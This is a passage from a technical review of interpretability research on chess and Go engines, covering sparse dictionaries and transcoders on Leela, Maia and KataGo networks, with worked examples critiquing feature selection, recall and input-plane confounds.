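Poupart says that he cherry-picked both the features and the boards. For each of these two features, he chose two boards from the 16 samples that activated it most. An average feature is active on about 46,000 squares in 20,000 positions, so 16 samples are about one in 2,900 of its activations.

The selection could also easily turn up convincing pairs by chance. There are 120 ways to choose two boards from 16, so 2,048 features offer about 246,000 pairs. If one pair in a thousand seemed to share a chess theme by accident, there would be nearly 250 such pairs to choose from.

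The 16 samples may also be less varied than they seem. Each is the vector for one square, so all 16 could come from a single board if the feature is strong all over it. Taking at most one sample per game would prevent this.

Hand-picked examples can show that a feature's activity looks meaningful on at least some boards and provide a starting point for later tests, but they can't show what share of the dictionary is readable or how often a proposed meaning is right. According to Poupart's project page, workshop reviewers raised much the same complaint, that nobody had thoroughly checked whether each feature had a single meaning or whether the examples were representative. The poster lists "shallow feature interpretation" among the limitations. A better sample would be, say, 50 features drawn at random, counting the unreadable ones too. The demo in Hugging Face's *Contrastive Sparse Auto-Encoders*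 is a convenient place to start.

### Grouping the features into a tree

Reading 2,048 features by hand takes a long time, so Poupart tried to organise them automatically with agglomerative clustering. This method starts with every feature in its own group, repeatedly merges the two most similar groups, and records the merges as a tree. He also considered having a language model describe the features, as other researchers have done, but objected that this adds another black box.

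Suppose four features have these strengths on four squares:

| Feature | Strengths |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 0, 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 2, 2 |
| D | 0, 0, 2, 1 |

A and B have a correlation of 1, so they merge first. C and D have a correlation of 0.90 and merge next, and the two pairs join last. Cutting the tree just below the last merge gives two groups, and cutting it lower gives more. A researcher could then read a few features from each group instead of all of them.

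Poupart's tree appears to cover the d-features. Many of these features were outliers, but some formed clusters based on their activation patterns. Features in the same cluster had decoder directions no more similar than those of features in different clusters.

This mismatch is unsurprising because the two measures capture different relationships. One feature might mark a rook and another might mark the open file it stands on. These features are often active on the same square, but they add different information and need different directions. Features that identify the piece on a square as a knight or a bishop are never both active there, but their directions may overlap if the network treats the two pieces similarly.

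The sparsity penalty adds to the mismatch. If two features with perpendicular directions of length one are always active together at strength 1, they add 2 to the penalty before multiplying by λ. A single feature of length one pointing along their sum would give the same reconstruction but add only √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore tends to merge features that are always active together, and the features that remain in a cluster are ones that sometimes occur separately.

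The clusters may group features that activate mostly on the same part of the board or in the same game, rather than features that share a meaning in chess. Workshop reviewers objected that the paper neither labelled the clusters nor examined the similarity within them. Poupart replied that he had no clear idea how to fix this and might remove the clustering, and the poster omits it.

### Features for a single continuation

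Poupart identifies two kinds of unwanted feature, one of which is specific to a single continuation. His example is active on almost every square of one board, which was among its strongest samples, and inactive on an arbitrarily chosen board. He describes such features as lookup tables. They help reconstruct the activations for one line of play but represent nothing that carries over to others.

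The two boards don't prove this. A feature for a rare type of endgame could look the same if the network copies the endgame type to every square, which the squeeze-and-excitation step allows it to do. Some inputs also have the same value on every square. In lczerolens, the plane for the fifty-move rule contains the raw count of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move. After 40 such half-moves, it has 40 on every square, while the piece planes contain only zeros and ones. A feature for a high count could therefore be active all over the board after a long manoeuvring phase. Changing only the count would show whether this is the cause.

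To tell a rare concept from a lookup table, we can count the games in which the feature is active:

| | Lookup table | Rare endgame |
|---|---|---|
| Active squares | 360 | 360 |
| Positions | 6 | 6 |
| Games | 1 | 6 |

Both features are active on 60 squares in each of six positions. The first column is possible because the same root can appear in the data six times, each time with a later position at a different depth. Counting positions would not distinguish the two features, so games have to be counted instead.

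Finding the feature off on one arbitrary board adds little evidence, because a feature that occurs in 1% of games would be off on almost any board. If it stays off in 300 unrelated games, we can be about 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than 1% of games.

Features active on less than 0.1% of inputs are usually counted as dead, which can hide this fault. In a test set with 40,000 continuations, a feature active on every square of only one continuation would be active on 0.0025% of inputs. Some features counted as dead could therefore be lookup tables for continuations in the training data.

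### The board flips after every move

Leela's input always shows the board from the perspective of the player to move, so the encoding changes after every move. A white rook on a1 is encoded as one of the mover's rooks on a1 when White is to move, and as one of the opponent's rooks on a8 when Black is to move. A feature for the mover's rooks might therefore have strengths of 2, 0, 2 and 0 on this rook over four consecutive positions, even though the rook never moves. Poupart calls this "blinking".

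Flipping the board does not cause problems for the network. All eight boards in one input have the same perspective, and the program flips the policy back afterwards, according to a reply to Balaz (2020) in the Leela forum thread *Input planes for neural network*. Problems arise when a person or a dictionary compares positions with different players to move.

Poupart's contrastive dictionary makes this comparison. In its released examples, the later positions are 10 to 15 half-moves after the root, and at odd depths the player to move has changed. If the white king stays on g1, it appears on g1 in the root and on g8 in the later position. The joined vector at g1 then describes White's g1 in its first half and Black's g8 in its second. The two continuations still line up with each other because they have the same depth, but neither lines up with the root. Poupart suggests pairing black root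 boards with black later boards, which means using only even depths.

To find out whether a feature really treats the colours differently, we can reverse the ranks, swap the colours of all pieces, and give the move to the other side. If we do the same to the history and the castling rights, the encoding in lczerolens changes in only one of its 112 planes, the one that marks Black to move. Suppose a white rook on a1 can go to e1 to check a black king on e8:

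| Board | Player to move | Square to compare | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | White | e1 | 2.0 |
| Ranks and colours reversed | Black | e8 | 1.9 |
| Original pieces | Black | e1 | 0 |

The first two strengths are nearly equal, so this feature hardly depends on colour. If the second were 0.3, the feature would partly represent which colour is to move. The zero in the last row is expected because the rook now belongs to the opponent. For a contrastive dictionary, we would have to mirror both the root and the later position.

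Leela's flip reverses only the ranks, but AlphaZero's also reverses the files, according to McGrath and colleagues, so a1 becomes h8. A black king castled on g8 appears on g1 in Leela's coordinates but on b1 in AlphaZero's. Kingside features should therefore carry over between the colours more easily in Leela.

The flip can also put heat-map values on the wrong squares. When Black is to move, the default setting in lczerolens turns the board around but leaves the value for the network's a1 on the real a1 instead of a8. The alternative setting corrects this by reversing the ranks of the heat map, but it also reverses them when White is to move, so the user has to switch settings depending on the side to move.

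### The a1 feature

The other unwanted kind of feature is specific to one square. Poupart's example is active mostly on a1, though it is sometimes off there or active elsewhere. It also appears on a8 when he flips the heat map to match the model's view. Black's a8 becomes a1 in the network's input, so the feature probably marks a single square, the mover's queenside corner.

A heat map concentrated on one square is a warning sign, but it doesn't show whether the feature represents the square or something that often stands there. With a rook on a1 in many positions, both would look alike. Comparing a few cases separates them:

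| Feature | Own rook on a1 | Empty a1 | Own rook on h1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square a1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Any of the mover's rooks | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The mover's rook on a1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The third kind needn't be a fault, since a good dictionary should find such features according to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. Poupart objects to the first kind, which he calls over-generic. A heat map already shows which square it describes, so a feature that only marks a1 adds no information.

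The dictionary may still describe the network correctly. Zero padding at the edges lets a convolutional network identify a corner, and the autoencoder has to reconstruct whatever the activations contain. Its decoder uses the same bias for all 64 squares, so the bias can't correct a difference on just one. Suppose the activations on a1 always differ from the rest by a vector of length 3. Without a feature for this difference, the squared error on a1 is 9. With a feature of length one and λ = 0.4, the best strength is 2.8, and the error and penalty together come to 1.16, so learning an a1 feature lowers the loss.

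The a1 feature would be a fault of the dictionary if the network represented all corner rooks in the same way and the autoencoder learned a separate copy for a1. Its direction should then be nearly the same as that of a feature for h1. If the feature represents the square itself, its direction should instead resemble the average vector on a1 minus the average over the whole board. It should also reappear when we retrain the dictionary from different random weights, and disappear when we subtract each square's average before training. Poupart reports none of these comparisons, so the cause remains unknown.

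Even if the feature does mark a1, it might be a by-product of padding, and the network might never use it. Queenside castling would be a good test because it requires a rook on that square. A researcher could remove the feature in positions where queenside castling is legal and see whether the policy gives castling a lower probability. These positions are scarce in Poupart's sample, which starts after ten moves by each side, so the test would need earlier positions from the same games.

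## Dictionaries on Leela's newer transformer networks

Leela's strongest networks are now transformers. The largest dictionary study of a chess engine so far, by Lin and colleagues, uses one called BT4. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) describes their development. The project's first transformer, BT1, appeared in August 2022 and played about as well without search as T78, the project's best convolutional network. BT4, which followed in February 2024, was 270 Elo points stronger than T78 without search, while having slightly fewer parameters and using about 60% of the computation.

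### From filters to attention

A transformer works on a list of vectors called tokens. BT4 has one token for each of the 64 squares, and each token is a vector of 1,024 numbers. The input for each square is much the same as in the older networks. Jenner and colleagues relied on this layout in their look-ahead experiments, where they swapped activations on one square at a time.

Each of BT4's 15 layers has two parts. Attention moves information between squares, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network with one hidden layer, then processes each square separately. In attention, each square i computes a query vector qᵢ, and each square j computes a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The score for passing information from j to i is

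eᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + bᵢⱼ

where d is the length of the query and bᵢⱼ is a bias for that pair of squares. The network converts the 64 scores for square i into positive weights that add up to 1, multiplies each value by its weight, and adds the results to get what i receives. Each layer has 32 of these units, called heads, which run in parallel. Unlike a convolution, attention can move information from a1 to h8 in one step.

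Monroe and Chalmers found that most attention heads in a similar network match the way one type of piece moves. For instance, a bishop head at e4 attends to the squares along e4's diagonals, even after the last bishop has left the board.

A convolution has a separate weight matrix for each neighbour, so it distinguishes the square above from the square to the left. Attention has no built-in geometry, so if queries and keys depended only on the pieces, the network would treat the board as an unordered set of squares. BT4 therefore supplies positional information in three ways. It adds a learned vector to each square. It also gives every square a summary of the whole board at the start. Finally, a module called smolgen compresses the current position into a short vector and computes the biases bᵢⱼ from it, so the connection between two distant squares can be stronger in an open position than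 in a blocked one.

The choice of positional information matters a lot. Monroe and Chalmers trained three versions of a 6-million-parameter network and measured how often its top move matched the training target. A learned vector for each square gave 57.4%, a bias that depends only on the displacement between two squares gave 58.2%, and separate learned vectors for every pair of squares gave 59.3%. Doubling the size of the network would add only about 1.5 percentage points, less than the 1.9-point gap between the first and third versions.

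### What still repeats from square to square

The MLP and the query, key and value projections use the same weights on all 64 squares. Two squares with the same vector therefore get the same output from the MLP. One dictionary for all squares still makes sense for this reason, and it avoids most of the duplication that a whole-board dictionary would need.

However, a pattern of activations no longer necessarily moves with the pieces. In the earlier example, knights on c3 and f3 attack b5 and e5. In BT4, each of these squares starts with a different learned vector, and the bias between c3 and b5 can differ from the bias between f3 and e5.

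Suppose an attack on a square adds the vector 2u to that square's activations, and the square's location adds a vector p(square). The activations are then 2u + p(b5) for an attack on b5 and 2u + p(e5) for an attack on e5. A dictionary can represent both attacks with one feature for u, though it may use other features for the locations. If the network instead used clearly different directions for attacks on b5 and e5, the dictionary would need two attack features. This is possible but inefficient for the network, because the shared MLP would need separate units to respond to each direction.

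The square where a feature activates can also be misleading. The Leela Chess Zero team noticed that about half of the attention heads in BT4's layer 12 attend to b2, b4 and a3 for no obvious reason. They suggest that the network may use these squares to store and pass on information about the whole board. A feature that activates strongly on b2 might then have little to do with b2. McGrath and colleagues raised the same problem for AlphaZero's later layers.

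### Transcoders and sparse attention

Poupart's autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives. Lin and colleagues instead used transcoders, which receive the input of an MLP and reconstruct its output:

f = TopK(E x + b)

ŷ = D f + b′

Here x is the MLP's input vector on one square, and ŷ approximates the output vector. An active feature therefore describes a step of computation. Its encoder weights detect a pattern in the input, such as an opposing piece that a pawn can capture, and its decoder direction is what the MLP adds in response.

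A transcoder can't replace attention, because it works on one square at a time. For this, Lin and colleagues used Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which splits attention into many small units. Each unit has its own attention weights but passes only a single number between squares. Its strength on square i is

zᵢ = Aᵢ₁ (w · x₁) + Aᵢ₂ (w · x₂) + … + Aᵢ₆₄ (w · x₆₄)

where A contains the attention weights and w is a learned vector that turns each square's activations into one number. For example, suppose a feature on h7 gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to d3, e4 and g7, whose numbers are 3, 1 and 0. Its strength is 2.1 + 0.2 + 0 = 2.3, and over 90% of that comes from d3. A Lorsa feature thus has two locations, the square where it is active and the square that supplied the information. If a bishop stands on d3, the feature might represent the bishop's control of h7.

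Every layer has one transcoder and one Lorsa module, each with 16,384 features, of which 30 are active per square. Over 15 layers this comes to 491,520 features. The training data was 800 million per-square vectors from 12.5 million positions in rated human games on Lichess.

Explained variance is above 0.6 for every module and lowest for attention in the middle layers, so the features miss up to 40% of the variation in the worst modules. Lin and colleagues also report that the average length of the error is less than 0.3 times that of the output. This sounds better but is easier to achieve, because the decoder's bias can supply a constant vector without any features. In a module at both limits, such a vector would account for roughly three quarters of the output's average squared length.

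### Ratings by chess players

Three players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored features from 1 to 5 for how consistent their activations were and how complex the pattern was. They also scored single MLP neurons as a baseline.

| | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Lorsa features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| Single neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The dictionary features were clearly easier to interpret than the neurons. The comparison may understate this advantage for Lorsa features, because the players saw only the squares where those features were active, not the source squares that the information came from. Hiding the source squares kept the test blind, since neurons and transcoder features don't have any.

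The complexity scores are low, so many of the consistent features probably represent simple things such as a piece on its square. The paper doesn't report how many features were rated, how they were selected, or how closely the players agreed. If the players saw only the examples that activated each feature most strongly, the scores don't cover weaker activations.

### Checking features against written rules

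For 21 features, Lin and colleagues went further and wrote a rule that a program can check on any board. Here precision is the share of a feature's active squares that satisfy the rule, and recall is the share of squares satisfying the rule on which it is active. Eight of the results show how much the two can differ:

| Proposed meaning | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
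| Opposing piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Target square of the network's top move | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Queen exchange | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Square defended by an opposing rook along a rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Target of a mate-in-one threat by the opponent's queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Square of the same colour as the player's own king's square | 100% | 8.6% |
| Starting square of the network's top move | 88.0% | 1.7% |

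The knight feature comes from the first layer and has a recall of 100%, so a single feature covers opposing knights on any square. The dictionary doesn't need separate copies for f6 and c6, even though the network adds a different learned vector to each square. This is an easy case because each square's input already includes the piece on it.

The figures for the mate threat mean that, out of 1,000 squares where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one, the feature is active on 100 and misses 900. It is also active on about 49 other squares, so it is right two times out of three, which is impressive for something so rare.

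Lin and colleagues attribute low recall mostly to feature splitting, in which several narrow features split a concept that a person would describe with one rule. One feature might respond to mates on h7 supported by a bishop, another to mates on the back rank. Measured against the general rule, each would have high precision but low recall. A related possibility is absorption, where a general feature stays inactive in some cases because a more specific one already covers them.

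But low recall alone doesn't prove that other features cover the missing cases. TopK keeps only 30 features per square, so a weaker feature can drop out when others are strong, and the network may not represent every threat. A better test would collect all the features that seem related to mate threats and count the squares where at least one is active. If ten features had 10% recall each and covered different threats, their combined recall would be 100%. Calculating recall separately for each square would also be useful. If one feature caught most threats on h7 and none on a7, the dictionary would be splitting the concept by location, as a whole-board dictionary does.

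A feature's label can also be incomplete when its precision is perfect. Half the board has the same colour as the king's square, so a feature that was active at random would have a precision of about 50% under that rule. The actual feature has a precision of 100%, but in an average position it is active on fewer than three of the 32 matching squares. The label leaves out whatever distinguishes those squares from the rest. The label for the starting-square feature is incomplete too, because the feature misses more than 98% of starting squares.

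All these figures depend on a cut-off. Lin and colleagues count a feature as active on a square only if its strength exceeds 10% of its maximum. Suppose a feature's maximum is 8, so the cut-off is 0.8, and 1,000 squares satisfy the rule:

| Strength of the feature | Squares that satisfy the rule | Other squares |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 300 | 50 |
| Between 0 and 0.8 | 100 | 350 |

The cut-off raises precision from 50% (400 out of 800) to 86% and lowers recall from 40% to 30%. Ignoring weak activations is reasonable if they are mostly noise, but they still contribute to the reconstruction, and the rule no longer describes them. The cut-off also depends on the single strongest example in the sample. Even with it, some tactical features reach only about 70% precision.

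The 21 features were selected from almost half a million, so we can't infer from them how much of the dictionary is readable. They are still much better evidence than Poupart's hand-picked rook-threat feature, because the rules can fail and the paper reports how often they do.

### Moving a rook's defence to h7

Lin and colleagues also changed features and measured the effect on BT4's moves. In one position, White can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. Black's rook on f7 can't defend h7 because Black's own knight on g7 is in the way. BT4 gives the mate a probability of 28.75%, compared with 35.8% for its top move, taking the knight with a pawn.

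The feature for squares that an opposing rook defends along a rank is correctly active on g7 and inactive on h7. (The printed rule for this feature mentions a knight, presumably by mistake.) Lin and colleagues copied the feature's strength from g7 to h7 in the first layer without changing the board. The probability of the mating move fell to 9.32%, reducing its odds by a factor of about four. Later features on h7 also changed in ways that fit the explanation. A feature for a knight blocking a rook's protection and one for a target of the queen turned off completely, and one for a checkmate target fell by 31.5%.

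This is stronger evidence than a heat map, because the feature affects the move in the direction that its label predicts. The intervention also adds the feature's direction to the network's real activations, so it preserves the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. But this is only one position, and the paper doesn't compare the result with copying an unrelated feature of the same strength to h7. The result would look much the same if the feature simply discouraged moves to a square, whether or not a defending rook mattered. To check this, we could copy the feature to a square where a pawn can capture a queen, since a defending rook shouldn't make that capture much less attractive.

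This kind of mistake has already happened with a similar network. *Fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight* examines an attention head in Maia-3, a transformer that predicts human moves. Earlier causal tests had suggested that the head detected knight forks, but tests on constructed positions showed that it mainly suppresses pointless knight moves.

### Dictionaries for Maia-3 and Maia-2

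Maia-3 also has one token per square. Monroe and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on two of the eight layers of an earlier Maia-3 checkpoint. Features in the first of these layers help reconstruct the MLP outputs of both, so a feature whose effect continues into the next layer doesn't need a second copy there. BT4's separate dictionaries do contain such copies. The directions of their bishop-movement features in layers 1, 7 and 8 have cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, compared with 0.17 for random pairs.

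The Maia-3 dictionary has 8,192 features. Its reconstruction error is 1.6% on activations scaled to a variance of one, so it explains about 98% of the variation. It may be this accurate because many more of its features are active at once. The paper gives its sparsity as 0.90. If that means 90% of the features are off, about 800 are active on each square, compared with 30 for BT4.

Monroe and colleagues annotated the first features in each layer, which is close to a random sample because the order is arbitrary. Of the 38 features with a published annotation, they call six uninterpretable and one only partly interpretable. The others include features for an enemy knight pinned by a bishop and for a square from which a knight can give check. Two have "either/or" labels, such as either a rook in the corner or a possible move by a centre pawn, which suggests that they mix unrelated things. Two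 others have almost the same label, a square that pawns of both sides control. One feature concerns weakened squares on b3, b6, f3 or f6 in the opening, so some of the dictionary is tied to particular squares. The labels come from the examples that activate each feature most strongly, and the paper doesn't test them with rules.

Maia-2 instead uses a convolutional network to produce eight channels and turns each channel into one token. The tokens are sometimes called patches, but each covers all 64 squares. *Playing Dumb* averages the MLP's output over the eight tokens and trains an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the result. Each feature then has one activation for the whole position, so we can't draw a heat map of where on the board it is active.

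Averaging removes the location labels, but some information about location remains. Probes on Maia-2's averaged activations, taken at a slightly different point in the network, detect 172 concepts with about 96% accuracy, including whether a piece on a particular square is under threat. A dictionary can capture such facts only with separate features for different squares or with combinations of features, so using Maia-2's averaged activations reintroduces the duplication that square vectors avoid.

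The features can still influence moves. *Playing Dumb* used positions in which Maia-2 blunders when imitating weak players but finds the best move when imitating strong ones. For each of 71 concepts, it amplified the features that best predicted the concept. At the lowest skill level, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 42.7%. Amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%, so merely disturbing the network can't explain most of the gain.

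### How much carries over to the residual networks

Lin and colleagues' dictionaries look more convincing than Poupart's, but the two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Poupart | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 10 convolutional blocks, 128 channels | 15 transformer layers, 1,024 numbers per square |
| What the dictionary reconstructs | Activations for two positions joined together | Outputs of single MLP and attention modules |
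| Features per dictionary | 2,048 | 16,384 |
| Active features per input | About 73 | 30 |
| Training positions | 200,000 roots | 12.5 million |
| Games | Between engines | Between people |
| Explained variance | 0.81 | Above 0.6 |

We can't conclude from this that residual networks are harder to interpret, because the type of dictionary could account for part of the difference. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained sparse autoencoders and transcoders on the same language model and data, and found the transcoder features significantly more interpretable. The explained variances aren't comparable either, since one is for the accumulated activations after a block and the other is for what a single module adds.

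Simple features probably carry over to residual networks. Both kinds of network receive the same piece placements and learn to predict moves and results, so a per-square dictionary for a residual network should also be able to find an opponent's knight with one feature. It is less clear whether features that connect distant squares carry over. In BT4, a single attention step can link a bishop on d3 to h7, a square it controls. Convolutions build up that link over several blocks, and a residual network may not have a single feature for it. The last layers may differ too. BT4's policy head scores a move from the vectors on its starting and target squares, and Lin and colleagues found that in the later layers, the features with the most influence on a move are concentrated on those two squares. The older networks have a different policy head, so their last layer may not be organised this way.

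Transcoders are also harder to apply to a residual tower. BT4's MLP processes each square separately, but a residual block's output on a square depends on a 5×5 patch. For Poupart's network, the transcoder would need 3,200 inputs per square instead of 128, and it would still miss the whole-board information from the squeeze-and-excitation step.

Monroe and colleagues describe a convolutional Leela network with 195 million parameters and a transformer with 191 million. Training a plain autoencoder on square vectors from each, with the same games and explained variance, would allow a fairer comparison by removing most of the differences in the table. The rule checks don't require a new dictionary, since a program could run them on Poupart's.

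## Go engine networks and what a dictionary for them must handle

No published study seems to have trained a sparse dictionary on a Go engine. The dictionaries for other board games, such as Monroe and colleagues' transcoder, cover only chess and Othello. But researchers have examined Go networks in other ways, and their findings suggest what a dictionary would have to handle.

### Liberties, eyes and ladders

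Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19×19 grid. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. A group with only one liberty left is in atari.

An eye is an empty space that a group surrounds. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it.

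In a ladder, the defender extends a group that is in atari to gain a second liberty, the attacker reduces it to one liberty again, and this repeats one step further along a diagonal. The attacker captures the group if the ladder reaches the edge of the board, but the group escapes if the ladder first runs into another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker. A ladder can last dozens of moves, so its outcome may depend on a single stone in the opposite corner.

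### Channels that keep their meaning

The 2023 study of Leela Zero cited earlier examined a network with 40 residual blocks and 256 channels. The input contains only the stones in the last eight positions and the player to move, so the network must compute anything it represents about liberties or ladders.

The researcher first took the activations after each block and passed them directly to the policy head. By about the tenth block, the highest-scoring moves were close to the final ones, but the full set of probabilities wasn't close until after the thirtieth. The policy head was trained only on the last block's activations, so this works only if many channels keep roughly the same meaning from the earlier blocks to the last.

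Some individual channels are readable. Throughout the tower, a few show where each player's stones are. Channel 166 looks like a map of the policy. Even in the first block it is active only on empty points, and in later blocks it increasingly resembles the final move probabilities. Other channels change roles partway through the tower, after a block adds a large negative number and the ReLU sets the result to zero.

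Locations are less reliable than channels. The policy head combines two maps of good moves. One is shifted down a row, which leaves the top row free for information about passing. A per-square dictionary could therefore have two features for a good move, one active on the right point and one active on the point below it. The second would be confusing on a heat map until someone noticed the shift.

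The study's clearest result concerns ladders. The researcher built 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether they had a ladder breaker. The network typically gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it. The researcher then ran the network on the boards without a breaker and swapped in activations from the boards with one. Swapping only channel 118 in the first five blocks produced 79.9% of the drop in log probability, enough to lower the probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. Swapping the next most important channel produced 15.7% of the drop.

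However, channel 118 doesn't detect ladders, since it hardly changed when the researcher moved a stone so that there was no longer a ladder. It also covers only one of the four diagonal directions, and the other three seem to have similar channels. The researcher identified 154 combinations of block and channel that help compute channel 118, but together they accounted for only about 40% of its effect.

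### What a dictionary would have to add

A dictionary would be of little use if its features were just single channels, such as channel 118. This is a real possibility, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that nearly half of the active transcoder features in the late layers of language models are single neurons. For a Go dictionary, we can check this by scaling a feature's direction to length one and squaring its largest entry, which gives the share of the squared length on that channel. An entry of 0.95 gives a share of about 90%, while a direction spread evenly over 20 channels has 5% on each.

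A dictionary could improve on channel 118 by separating cases that the channel combines. One feature might mark a breaker in the path of an actual ladder, while another might mark a stone that is merely on the diagonal. The dictionary might also include directions that represent the intermediate steps among those 154 combinations, which the researcher could not interpret one by one.

Single channels may be harder to read in KataGo than in Leela Zero. Leela Zero applies a ReLU to each channel after every skip connection, which encourages separate content to stay in separate channels. KataGo applies the ReLU at the start of each block's own calculation, and the skip connection passes on the sum unchanged, so the activations between blocks can be negative. A sparse autoencoder can handle negative activations, but the non-negative factorisation that McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero cannot.

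### Probes for Go terms

The linear probes in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* give some idea of which layers to choose for a dictionary. The paper probes ELF OpenGo and a weaker network trained to imitate human games. Some labels came from a program that checked the board for eyes, ladders, walls (four or more stones in a row) and cuts (moves that keep two groups apart). Others recorded whether a reviewer's comment on the position used a particular Go term.

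The results below are AUC values. An AUC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one, so random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

| Label | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns on the board (average) | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Go terms in comments (average) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| "Ko" (a repeating capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| "Eye" | 0.67 | 0.73 |
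| "Sente" (the initiative) | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Probes for board patterns did best in early layers, and probes for terms in comments did best in later ones. A dictionary meant to find eyes and walls should probably start with the early layers, and one meant to find vaguer ideas should start with the later layers.

The comments are noisy labels because reviewers often don't mention obvious eyes. The ordinary word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most of the Go terms, so a probe can also do well by detecting the situations in which reviewers use a word.

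Ladders were the hardest of the four board patterns, even though the label simply marks any move that takes a group from one liberty to exactly two, whether or not the ladder works. A probe could therefore get a perfect score without any information about ladder breakers. Calling a dictionary feature "ladder" is ambiguous unless the researcher specifies whether it marks the shape, the breaker or the outcome.

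### Interactions between stones in KataGo

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, broke down KataGo's evaluation into contributions from sets of stones. They measured the evaluation v as the log odds that White wins. For two stones A and B, the interaction is

I(A, B) = v(A and B) − v(A only) − v(B only) + v(neither)

If the four values are 2, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, the interaction is 1.25, the part of the evaluation that appears only when both stones are present. The general formula extends this to larger sets. The method also looks for effects that appear when at least one stone of a set is present, and uses an L1 penalty to find a sparse mixture of the two kinds of effect.

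In each position, ten selected stones, five white and five black, could be kept or removed, while the rest stayed fixed. This gives 1,024 boards per position, one for each combination of the ten. About 100 to 250 interactions among these stones were usually enough to explain the evaluation of a position, and over 90% of the possible interactions had little effect. Professional players recognised some of the resulting patterns, such as a stone that wastes a move, and were puzzled by others.

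This method breaks down the network's output, not its activations, so it can't show which layer a pattern appears in. It also produces a new list of patterns for every position, whereas a dictionary uses the same features for all positions. The patterns are simple partly because one version of the method adds an extra penalty for sets of six or more stones. The results could still help test a dictionary. If three stones matter only in combination, a feature for that shape should switch off when we remove any one of them.

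### More points, eight orientations and long groups

A Go position supplies 361 square vectors, one for each point, so 200,000 positions would give 72.2 million, compared with 12.8 million in chess. That makes a whole-board dictionary even less practical than in chess. A per-square dictionary also works on any board size. Wu trained KataGo on boards from 9×9 to 19×19, and version 1.16.0, released in 2025, supports boards up to 50×50. We could train a dictionary on one size and check whether its features keep their meaning on another.

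The rules of Go are the same in all eight orientations of the board (four rotations and their mirror images). Weight sharing doesn't cover these orientations, so the network may need a separate direction for each orientation of a pattern. Leela Zero seems to need separate directions for ladder breakers.

| Pattern | Distinct orientations |
|---|---|
| A stone in a group with two liberties | 1 |
| A stone with an opposing stone on exactly one side | 4 |
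| A ladder running along a diagonal | 4 |
| A stone with a friendly stone a knight's move away | 8 |

In the worst case, a dictionary with 2,048 features would have room for only 256 patterns that have eight distinct orientations. Gorton's group crosscoder is therefore more useful for Go than for chess. With 256 channels and 2,048 features, a version that covers all eight orientations has about 4.7 million weights.

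Groups, a natural unit that chess lacks, raise a different problem. A group's number of liberties depends on all its stones, so a liberty feature should be about equally strong on each of them, and averaging it over the stones gives one number per group. But convolutions alone carry information only two points per block. In a chain of 41 stones, a liberty at one end can affect the vector at the other end only after 20 blocks. A feature in the fifth block can at most represent the liberties within about ten points, so it would look correct on small groups but wrong on long ones.

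Two or three of KataGo's blocks compute the average and maximum of some channels over the whole board, which is a shortcut for moving information across it. Like Leela's squeeze-and-excitation step, this sends the same information to every point, so it doesn't directly show which liberties belong to which group.

### Inputs that already contain the answer

KataGo's input has 18 planes. Some show the stones and recent moves. Three mark stones whose group has exactly one, two or three liberties. Another three mark stones that the opponent could capture in a ladder on the current turn, one turn ago or two turns ago, and one marks moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder. Two show areas that are safe even if their owner passes every turn. A separate program calculates all of this before the network runs.

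A "ladder feature" in KataGo may therefore be nothing more than a copy of an input plane. To find out, we could change the plane without changing the stones:

| Ladder according to the stones | Ladder plane | Feature that copies the plane | Feature computed from the stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | On | On | On |
| Works | Off | Off | On |
| Fails | On | On | Off |
| Fails | Off | Off | Off |

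The two middle rows are inputs that never occur in training, so the network might behave oddly on them. A safer control is a network that lacks these planes, such as Leela Zero or a version of KataGo that Wu trained without the Go-specific inputs. That version reached a rating of 1,168 after about two days' worth of computation, compared with 1,329 for the full version. If a similar ladder feature appears in such a network, the network must have computed it.

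Liberty features can reveal more of what the network computes for itself, because the input planes count liberties only up to three. A feature that distinguishes groups with five liberties from groups with eight can't be a direct copy of an input plane.

### Groups that form a ring

KataGo has a known weakness that would make a good test for a liberty feature. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo itself. This opponent loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of its games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a superhuman setting. KataGo still lost 72% of the games when it searched ten million positions per move.

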